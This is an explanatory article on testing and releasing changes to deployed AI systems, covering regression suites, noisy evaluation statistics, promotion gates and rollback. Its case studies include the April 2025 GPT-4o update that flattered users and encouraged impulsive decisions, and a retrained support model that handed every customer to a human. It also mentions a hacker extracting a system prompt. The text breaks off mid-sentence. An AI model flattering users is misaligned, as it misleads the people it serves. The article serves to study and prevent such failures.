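# Automatic changes to deployed AI systems: drift detection, release tests, regression suites and rollback

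## How a deployed AI system is changed, and why each change needs a test

A deployed AI system is a model used in a product, such as a chatbot that answers customers, an assistant that edits code or a tool that summarises filings. The system also includes a prompt with standing instructions, tools the model can call, documents it can search and a few numerical settings. These parts and the exact model version make up the system's configuration, which operators revise often. Engineers can make each revision by hand, but in some systems software called a controller now does part of the work. It decides when to re-evaluate the system, tests proposed changes, and releases, rejects or reverses them. The configuration now serving users is called the incumbent, and a proposed replacement is called a candidate.

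Suppose customers of a food-delivery company complain that its support assistant asks too many questions before refunding a cold meal. An engineer adds a line to the prompt telling the assistant to settle refunds in as few messages as possible, and the complaints stop. Two weeks later, the finance team finds refunds on accounts whose owners never asked for one, because the assistant now skips the identity check. The instruction to check identity is still in the prompt, unchanged. A case like this, which the old version handles correctly and the new version gets wrong, is called a regression.

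The story is invented, but this kind of failure is common. Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, examined 35 business agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai, and repeatedly found the same few failures, such as omitting the authentication check or asking why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether the customer can. In these cases the model has the knowledge it needs but does not follow the procedure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes teams without tests as stuck in a loop where "fixing one failure creates others". One of Anthropic's own fixes caused a new problem in April 2026. The company added a prompt line to shorten its programming assistant's replies, found that the line hurt code quality, and withdrew it after four days (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

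*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as coding agents on chains of successive requests involving the same code. For every model, the most common kind of first failure was a regression, in which the agent did what the request asked but broke something else. Regressions made up 37 to 55% of first failures, depending on the model. An existing test failed in 1,251 regressions, and in 1,111 of those the test belonged to an earlier request in the same chain, so the agent had broken its own earlier work. A language model assigned the failure labels, so the percentages are only indicative. The agents were editing code, and the problem is probably worse with prompts, since one line of a prompt can affect every reply.

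### What can change, and who proposes it

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts that can be changed: the model, its context (prompt and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects them.

The prompt is the easiest part to edit and restore. The harness is the wider set of prompts, tools, memory and code that turns a model into an agent; OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* also includes routing rules, output requirements and validation checks. Retrieval settings determine which documents the system searches and how many passages it gives the model. The model version often belongs to an outside provider, who may retire it or change how it runs. The weights are the numbers inside the model, which an operator can change only by training.

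Changing a model's weights can cause larger failures than prompt edits usually do. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) retrained a customer-service model for Keeta, the food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan. Over five rounds, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for the commercial model it was meant to replace. But when they used preference optimisation to train on the same small batch of repairs, the model learned to hand every customer straight to a human and passed 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% for the model trained with the method they kept.

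*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) argues that changes to code, data, models and prompts should all meet the same statistical standard, even a one-line prompt edit, and that human approval should be reserved for consequential changes. The refund story supports using a single standard, because one sentence caused the damage and a rule that exempted small edits would have missed it.

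A change may come from an engineer or from an optimiser, a program that writes new versions and keeps those that score well. OpenAI's tutorial *Self-Evolving Agents* builds a small optimiser around an assistant that summarises drug documentation. Four graders, including an LLM judge (a language model used to score another system's outputs), score each summary. When the scores are too low, a second model rewrites the assistant's prompt. After five rewrites, the prompt forbade the assistant to paraphrase, omit or summarise anything, even though its task was to summarise. Two of the graders reward exact chemical names and closeness to the source text, which pushed the optimiser towards prompts that preserve the original wording.

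An agent can also propose its own changes. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* suggests a loop in which a model edits its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the rest of the test suite checks that existing features still work. Systems vary in how much people still decide. Jiang and colleagues classify them as human in the loop (a person reviews every update), human on the loop (updates run automatically but people control release), or closed loop (nobody intervenes). They place their own system in the second group. Gao and colleagues call full autonomy an aspiration, not the current norm.

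### The controller's loop

Whoever proposes the change, the controller goes through much the same steps.

The process begins with monitoring. For the refund assistant, this might mean scoring a sample of each day's conversations or rerunning a fixed set of test conversations, as Chaitanya and Gundakaram do daily. A falling score, a new model version or a scheduled date then triggers a closer look. The score can fall through drift, when the operator has edited nothing but customers ask new things, the provider has altered the model, or the judge that scores the conversations has changed.

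Before proposing a change, Jiang and colleagues sort each failure by cause, because retraining a model will not fix a broken refund tool or a badly written policy. Only failures that they trace to the model become training material.

The controller then tests the candidate, and the choice of cases determines which failures the test can catch. Anthropic's sample test for a refund conversation checks the company's records: the ticket is resolved, the refund has been processed, and the agent called the identity-verification tool. An assistant that only says it issued a refund fails. The candidate also has to run on a golden regression suite, a saved set of cases that used to work, with agreed correct outcomes. The suite includes past failures that have since been fixed. OpenAI's tutorial has no such suite. Its loop takes one document section at a time and rewrites the prompt until that section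 passes. In the printed run, it never tests the new prompt on earlier sections, so a rewrite could undo an earlier success without any sign in the scores.

The next step is the promotion gate, a rule that determines from the test evidence whether the candidate replaces the deployed version. Jiang and colleagues require a combined test score at least as high as the deployed version's, then a comparison on live traffic, then a person's approval. An operator may also release the candidate to a small share of users first, which is called a canary release. If the candidate fails the gate, the deployed version stays in place.

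After promotion, the controller keeps monitoring the new version and, if it performs badly, restores an earlier configuration recorded as having worked. This process, called rollback, depends on complete records. The OpenAI tutorial stores each prompt with its model name and can return to any earlier version, which is enough for a simple demonstration. In the refund assistant, restoring last month's prompt would not restore last month's behaviour if the retrieval settings had changed since. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore recommends that operators version the whole configuration together and test rollback before they need it.

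### Two ways for the gate to be wrong

A gate can let through a harmful change, which then reaches users directly. It can also block a good change, leaving users with a fault that somebody has already fixed. This second error is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks.

Strictness alone doesn't solve this. Chaitanya and Gundakaram repair a prompt until every test passes, and their most complex agents have 112 tests on average. Take a candidate that passes each of 112 tests 99% of the time, independently. It gets through all of them in one sitting only about a third of the time, so a gate that demands a clean sheet turns away a very good candidate on two tries out of three. (Their own agents evidently do better than that: they report that 99% of daily runs were clean, with the model's sampling randomness turned down to zero.)

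A lax gate is no better, because test scores are noisy. A test uses a limited number of cases, and another equally fair selection would give another score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of this wobble, for pass-or-fail cases:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share correct and n is the number of cases. For an assistant that gets 80% of 200 tickets right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 5.5 points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 74.5% and 85.5%.

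When two versions are each scored on a separate set of 200 tickets, both scores vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. If the gate promotes any candidate that scores at least as well as the current version, it will promote a candidate that is truly 3 points worse about one time in four and reject one that is truly 3 points better about one time in five.

Many real tests are less precise than even these figures suggest, because the figures assume unrelated cases. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error that accounted for this grouping was three times the one that ignored it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. A model can also answer the same ticket differently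 on a second run.

A paired comparison gets more out of the same tickets. It runs incumbent and candidate on identical cases and counts where they differ. A hard ticket tends to be hard for both, so the luck of drawing many hard tickets cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In symbols, for incumbent A and candidate B:

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The more often the two systems succeed and fail on the same tickets, the larger the covariance and the smaller the noise. Suppose the incumbent solves 160 of 200 tickets and the candidate solves 166. If the candidate solves eight tickets that the incumbent failed and fails two that it solved, the standard error of the 3-point gain is about 1.6 points, against 3.9 on separate sets of tickets. If those counts are 26 and 20, the gain is the same but the standard error is 3.4, so pairing adds very little precision. It still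 identifies the 20 tickets that only the incumbent solved, which the two averages don't show.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging costs money because every extra answer requires another run.

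### Tuned variables and three verdicts

With this much noise, a gate that can only accept or reject a change will often do so without enough evidence. In the position paper *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables*, Busany (April 2026) proposes adding a third outcome. Busany also proposes that the operator maintain a versioned space of allowed configurations, together with the test set and the release rule, instead of following the usual practice of finding the best settings and keeping them.

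A setting counts as a tuned variable if it affects behaviour that someone evaluates from outside, if its permitted values can change with the environment, if changing it requires statistical re-validation and not just code review, and if the operator versions its values. Busany's running example is a support assistant with five such variables: three models, three retrieval depths, two prompt templates, conversation history on or off, and five options for the number of earlier messages, from zero to eight. These give 180 combinations. One structural rule (history off means zero earlier messages) cuts them to 108, and a cost cap or an unavailable model removes more. Testing all 108 on 500 tickets would take 54,000 runs, so in practice the evaluation budget (the limit on runs, labels or money for testing) allows only a partial search.

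The operator reopens evaluation when the permitted values, the structural rules, what the environment allows, the test set, or the release rule changes. Scheduled reviews and observed drift also reopen it. If a provider withdraws the model that the deployed system uses, the operator needs a compliant fallback. If the test set changes, the operator has to run the deployed system on the new set before comparing any candidate with that system. If only the release rule changes, the operator judges the existing evidence under the new rule before searching for new candidates.

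The gate returns pass, defer or fail. A new version passes only if it beats the incumbent by more than a stated margin, at a stated level of confidence, and stays within every safety limit. If the evidence is inconclusive, the gate returns defer and the incumbent stays. In Busany's example, the incumbent answers 84.0% of 500 tickets correctly and the required gain is 1.0 percentage point.

| Candidate | Gain in quality (interval) | Other evidence | Verdict |
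|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.020 (0.012 to 0.028) | Bias rate 0.038 to 0.062; the limit is 0.05 | Fail |
| Second | 0.005 (−0.003 to 0.013) | Safe | Defer |
| Third | 0.018 (0.011 to 0.025) | Safety, cost and latency acceptable | Pass |

The example shows that a candidate can be rejected despite having the largest gain, as the first one is. That verdict is debatable because the candidate's bias interval extends to both sides of the limit. The evidence therefore does not establish a breach, and the paper's definition says to defer when evidence is inconclusive. Failing the candidate anyway means rejecting any candidate that has not been shown to be safe. That is a reasonable policy, but an operator should write it down, because a deferred candidate can be resubmitted with more data.

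The numbers are illustrative and unsuitable for planning a test. On 500 tickets, a gain of 0.005 is two and a half tickets, which single pass-or-fail outcomes cannot produce. The intervals are also too narrow for such outcomes. A 2-point gain means a net ten more correct answers, and the noise is smallest if the candidate fixed exactly ten and broke none. The standard error would then be √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500), a little over 0.6 points, but the printed interval implies about 0.4. Averaging several runs per ticket could narrow the interval, but Busany does not specify how the scores arise and leaves the statistics of a working gate to later research.

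The difference would change the verdict on the third candidate. Under the same best-case assumption, its interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.0 points. The lower end is below the required 1.0, so the gate should defer. The operator would need about 1,060 tickets for the lower end to clear that margin, and more if the candidate broke any.

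## Updates that OpenAI and Anthropic released and then reversed

A promotion gate with many test cases can still let a bad change through. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew several updates that had passed the companies' own checks, and both published accounts of what went wrong. People proposed and approved these changes, but an automatic gate would have relied on much the same evidence (benchmark scores, user ratings, trials on a small share of traffic) and would probably have made most of the same mistakes.

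### GPT-4o, April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and completed the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

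OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest explanation. Models are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

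OpenAI also reviewed the combined model separately. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the test results and decided to launch the model.

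Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They report that the winning version in the A/B test, known internally as HH, stood out partly because its users were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before launch and OpenAI released the update anyway. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment.

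OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the release process. A sycophancy test might not have stopped the launch anyway, because the tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

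A public test for sycophancy had existed for 18 months. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, published in 2023, introduced SycophancyEval, with code and data. One part asks a model for feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution, then asks again with the user's opinion of the work added to the request. It counts how often the second response is more positive than the first. The work is the same both times, so its quality cannot explain a difference in the feedback. This paired comparison needs no user ratings.

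In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that the company should have had a sycophancy test but asked what it would have shown. The test might not have stopped HH, because the version HH replaced was sycophantic too. A rule that a candidate must be no worse than the current version can let a fault grow a little with each release, so a sycophancy test also needs a fixed limit.

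The A/B test measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery, so a larger test would only have measured the wrong thing more precisely. A canary release judged by the same ratings would have failed for the same reason. Reading what users wrote might have worked better, since vocal users began complaining as soon as the update was out.

During the rollback, OpenAI could edit the prompt within hours, but it replaced the model over about a day to keep the service stable. Fortune (2025) reported wording that a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted from the prompt. The earlier text included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later text included instructions to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. The new wording would have been a weak fix for a tendency that came from training, and OpenAI relied on it only briefly.

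OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of the versions that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Operators call a version known-good because it passed the tests they had at the time. An operator who adds a test after a failure should also run it on older versions before rolling back to any of them.

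OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' judgement. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Giving testers a veto will sometimes block a good update because they dislike an unfamiliar tone, but that seems acceptable for a product that 500 million people were using each week.

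By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing a new version's regressions at release. On 29 October it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT accounts, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

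On a test of mental-health conversations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.97, or about 1.4 points. The drop is then 2.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI evidently judged the change worthwhile, but its release note included no comparative results for flattery, so users can't tell how much the update reduced it.

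### Anthropic's servers, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models. None came from a new model or prompt, so a release test that checks only new models and prompts would not have run.

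From 5 August, a routing error at Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once (a token is a word or piece of a word). On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers during this period. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

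Some arithmetic shows how hard this was to find from average quality. Suppose the correct servers give a good answer to 80% of requests and the wrong ones to 60%. (These rates are invented.) To detect a drop of d between two separate samples at the usual 5% level, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 / d)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ]

scored requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Even then the test has only an even chance of finding the drop.

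| Comparison | Drop in success rate | Requests needed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic before and after, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | About 480,000 |
| All traffic before and after, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | About 1,300 |
| Correct servers against wrong servers | 20 points | About 40 |

In the worst hour, comparing the two kinds of server takes about a thirtieth as many requests as averaging all traffic. At the early rate of 0.8%, it takes about one twelve-thousandth as many. Sticky routing would raise all three figures somewhat, since one user's requests are not independent. Counting the short requests that arrived at the long-context servers would have been simpler still, because it requires no quality score. A benchmark sent directly to a correctly configured server would have missed the error, however many questions it contained. Anthropic has since promised to run quality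 tests continuously on its production systems, a task suited to automated drift monitors.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers, which use Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word or a program might have an obvious syntax error. Anthropic's status notice, which Willison quoted, dated the decline in Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, a period of 56.5 hours. The company rolled back the change for that model, then found that Opus 4 had the same problem. Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted text until 2 September. When one model shows a fault after a shared change, the operator should check every other model that received the change before calling the rollback complete.

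A broad benchmark could easily miss a few stray characters. A simple program that checks replies to English prompts for unexpected writing systems would catch them, and Anthropic added such a test to its deployment process. This test would not catch the syntax errors, which require a parser to detect, or an incorrect English word.

An earlier fix had been hiding the compiler bug, and a later fix removed that protection. To write each token, Claude calculates probabilities for all possible next tokens and chooses at random among the likelier ones. The software must first find those likelier tokens, using probabilities spread across many chips. On TPUs, Anthropic used approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the k most probable tokens, with some inaccuracy among the least probable.

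In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that the TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was zero. This was a serious error because the model should always choose the most probable token at that setting. The engineers added a workaround.

The following August they found what they took to be the root cause. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Near 0.4, the 16-bit numbers in this format are about 0.002 apart, so a probability of 0.4012 becomes 0.4004. Suppose one step records 0.4012 as the highest probability and another looks for a token that reaches it. The right token now has the value 0.4004, fails the comparison and disappears. (The real calculation is more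 complicated, but this is the kind of disagreement involved.)

On 26 August, Anthropic deployed code that fixed the mismatch and removed the December workaround, which the engineers believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had accidentally been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Without the workaround, this bug could again make the most probable token disappear.

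Replaying the old failure might not have prevented this. The August work included a small program that reproduced the precision mismatch, and such a program would pass once the mismatch was fixed. The top-k bug appeared or disappeared depending on batch size, the operations that ran before and after it, and whether debugging tools were on. A useful regression test would instead have to check that the most probable token remains available across many batch sizes. Anthropic later found that its test code for the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so comparing the new code's results on those processors and on the deployment chips would have been a good test before release.

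Releasing the two changes separately would also have helped. If the engineers had deployed the new code with the workaround still in place and removed the workaround a week later, the removal would have been the likely cause of any failures that began after it.

Anthropic again rolled the change back piecemeal, starting with Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. A public notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September described the incident as resolved, but further user reports led the company to reverse the change for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there. It then replaced approximate top-k with exact top-k, which it had found was no longer much slower.

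Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups, but it concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The faults were hard to detect partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a programming agent writes a broken line, sees the error message and fixes it, a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user saw the error. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

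A canary group helps only if its members encounter the fault and somebody measures the effect. Of 1,000 requests in early August, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers, too few to noticeably change an average. The compiler bug depended on batch size, so a lightly loaded canary server might never have triggered it. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine. A dated record of every change, including changes to routing, would have made that connection easier.

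Anthropic's engineers later used more exact measurements to make Claude.ai faster. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week effort in August 2026 in which Claude wrote speed improvements and people approved each one. Elapsed time was too noisy to use for accepting or rejecting changes, so Claude used repeatable counts, such as the number of processor instructions. After one improvement, an automatic check rejected any change that raised the count again, a protection the December workaround lacked. The team says that none of the 3,000 changes caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback, which is encouraging, though an instruction count is much easier to define than a good answer.

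### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Seven months after the server faults, users were again complaining about Claude, this time about its programming agent. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained that three changes to the harness had caused the decline, the first two of which overlapped in time.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
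| Clearing of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems. Comparing their results with those of the affected users helps show whether a fault lies in the harness or the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that apparent declines in a model often come from the surrounding tools or infrastructure.

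**The effort setting.** Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. At the high setting, it sometimes thought so long that the program appeared frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. In internal tests, medium effort had slightly lowered Claude's intelligence and greatly shortened waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after 34 days the company made high effort the default again.

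The mistake was misjudging how much quality users would give up for speed. There was no bug, and the tests had detected the loss of quality. More test cases would have measured the loss more precisely but not shown whether users would accept it. A gradual rollout could have shown this by giving medium effort to a random tenth of users and tracking how many switched back to high and how often they abandoned a task, with the acceptable loss set before anyone looked at the results.

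**The caching bug**

Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps recently used text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour of inactivity, and the system then has to process the whole conversation again. The engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session.

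Instead, the code deleted older reasoning on every turn from then on, so each request kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message in the middle of a task, Claude lost even the reasoning behind that task. It became forgetful and repetitive, and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

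The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's staff. The tests missed the relevant case, a session left idle for more than an hour and then continued for several turns. A test could simulate the hour's wait, send five messages and check that the reasoning from all five was still there. Staff use was less informative because an unrelated change to the display of reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. A separate internal experiment also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic has promised that more employees will use the exact public version.

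Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This test of one known bug gives little indication of how many false alarms the newer model would raise in daily use. Review has become more important since then. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

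One of Anthropic's remedies is the soak period, a stretch of time in which a change runs in limited use before wider release. Some faults need time to appear, and a session must sit idle for an hour before this one can begin. The number of sessions matters as well. If a fault occurs in a fraction f of sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in n sessions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one session in a thousand, a soak period needs about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty session. Somebody must then notice the problem and recognise it as a fault. Anthropic plans soak periods for changes that could trade off against intelligence, but the caching change might not have qualified, since its designers saw it as an efficiency improvement.

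Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. The company tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release.

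A soak period would have been a poor safeguard here. Anthropic had already tested the update for several weeks, and repeating the same evaluations for longer would have measured the same abilities again. It needed to test a wider range of tasks.

The engineers found the cause through ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what it contributes. For each line of the prompt, they compare results with and without it:

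effect of a line = score with the full prompt − score without that line

A negative effect means that the line makes results worse. Both versions should run on the same tasks, as in any paired comparison, but even then a small effect takes many tasks to establish. If removing a line changes the result on 10% of tasks, an observed 3-point difference becomes significant at about 420 tasks, and an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference requires about 860. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks behind its 3% figure or say whether it meant percentage points. Acting on modest evidence was still sensible, because two models showed a similar drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line had little downside beyond longer replies.

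Ablating a 40-line prompt one line at a time requires 41 versions, including the original, and 61,500 runs if each version is tested on 500 tasks with three models. At the 5% significance level, about two harmless lines per model would appear to have an effect by chance, so any line that appears to have one needs a second test on new tasks. Removing lines one at a time can also miss combined effects. If two lines both require brevity, removing either may change nothing because the other still applies. Anthropic says that the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. But 40 lines contain 780 possible pairs, so an operator has the resources to test only those that plausibly interact.

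Anthropic now promises to run ablations and a broad suite of evaluations, separately on each model, for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. An average across models can hide a loss. If one of three models falls by 3 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only 1. In this case, the broader tasks exposed the fault rather than the separate results, since the drop appeared in both models that Anthropic named. Anthropic also now tells its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model they target. This rule would have limited the damage, because the length limits were written for Opus 4.7 but also went to users of two older models.

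Outside measurements of the decline are hard to interpret. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who said his team had measured a 47% fall in code quality. The figure combines defects, security problems and task completion, and Nolan does not say how it was measured, so it cannot be compared with Anthropic's 3%. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is not evidence that the harness got worse. Users' complaints were better evidence of the decline and came weeks earlier. Anthropic began investigating them in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor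 its staff's use of the product reproduced the faults.

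## A financial research agent measured before it was changed

To tell a real decline from normal variation, an operator has to know how much a system varies when nobody changes it. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this variation for one agent in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* and then let an automatic optimiser revise the agent.

The agent comes with Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, a benchmark of questions about company filings, such as how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's manage their inventory. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has seven tools, including web search, a search of US regulatory filings and a calculator. Another tool sends long filings to a second language model, which extracts the relevant passages. Of the benchmark's 927 questions, 27 are public. Galeone and colleagues used 18 of these for development and held back nine for a final test, with no company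 in both sets. Each question has a list of criteria for a good answer, and an LLM judge decides which ones an answer meets. The development questions have 149 criteria in total.

### Seven identical runs

The team ran the unmodified agent seven times on the 18 questions. It passed 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 criteria, and the cost per run ranged from $28.58 to $34.42. Results on individual criteria varied more than the totals. The totals for the third and fourth runs differ by only three, but 21 criteria changed between those runs, 12 from fail to pass and nine from pass to fail. Between other consecutive runs, 15 to 28 criteria changed.

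Little of this variation came from the judge, which voted three times on every criterion and gave differing votes in only 12 of 1,043 cases. The agent's own steps varied between runs. For three companies, it opened the filing for the wrong financial year in some runs and the right one in others, so a regression test that runs such a case once can pass by luck.

Setting the model's sampling randomness to zero does not remove the variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found similar variation at that setting. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The agent put its patch in the wrong place in the first run and solved the task in the second.

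### A gate that promotes changes with no effect

AloLab, the optimiser that Galeone and colleagues tested, makes one change per round. A language model reads the records of the latest run and lists what went wrong. AloLab then picks one finding and changes one of six things: the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the set of enabled tools, the agent's model, the model that reads filings, or that second model's instructions. It runs the 18 questions once and compares the result with the parent, the last configuration it promoted.

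When the goal is to improve accuracy, the gate promotes a change if the pass rate rises by at least one percentage point and the cost rises by no more than 50%. When the goal is to cut cost, the cost must fall by at least 5%, and the pass rate must stay within 10 percentage points of the session's first run. A session ends after five rounds or two rejections in a row.

The seven baseline scores are enough to estimate how often the accuracy gate promotes a change that does nothing. Their standard deviation is 6.35 criteria, or 4.3 percentage points. The gate subtracts one noisy score from another, so the standard deviation of the difference is

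√2 × 6.35 ≈ 9.0 criteria

One percentage point of 149 criteria is 1.49. If the differences follow a normal distribution, a useless change clears the bar with probability

1 − Φ(1.49 / 9.0) ≈ 0.43

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The scores themselves give a similar answer: in 19 of the 42 ways to pick one of the seven runs as parent and another as candidate, the candidate is at least two criteria ahead. A change that truly lowers the pass rate by 3 points still gets through about a quarter of the time.

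A session gives the loop several chances to promote a useless change. It ends with nothing promoted only if the gate rejects the first two proposals, at which point it stops. If every proposal is useless, the session still promotes at least one about 60% of the time, after accounting for the first two being compared with the same parent score. *PACE* (2026) reports the same problem in experiments with small models, where 72 to 100% of the changes that a keep-if-better rule accepted were not improvements.

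The 5% threshold for cost is also too low. The seven bills have a standard deviation of about 6%, so a change that has no effect on cost appears to save 5% or more nearly 30% of the time.

### What a sound test costs

Repeated runs make the comparison more precise. The number of runs needed for each version is

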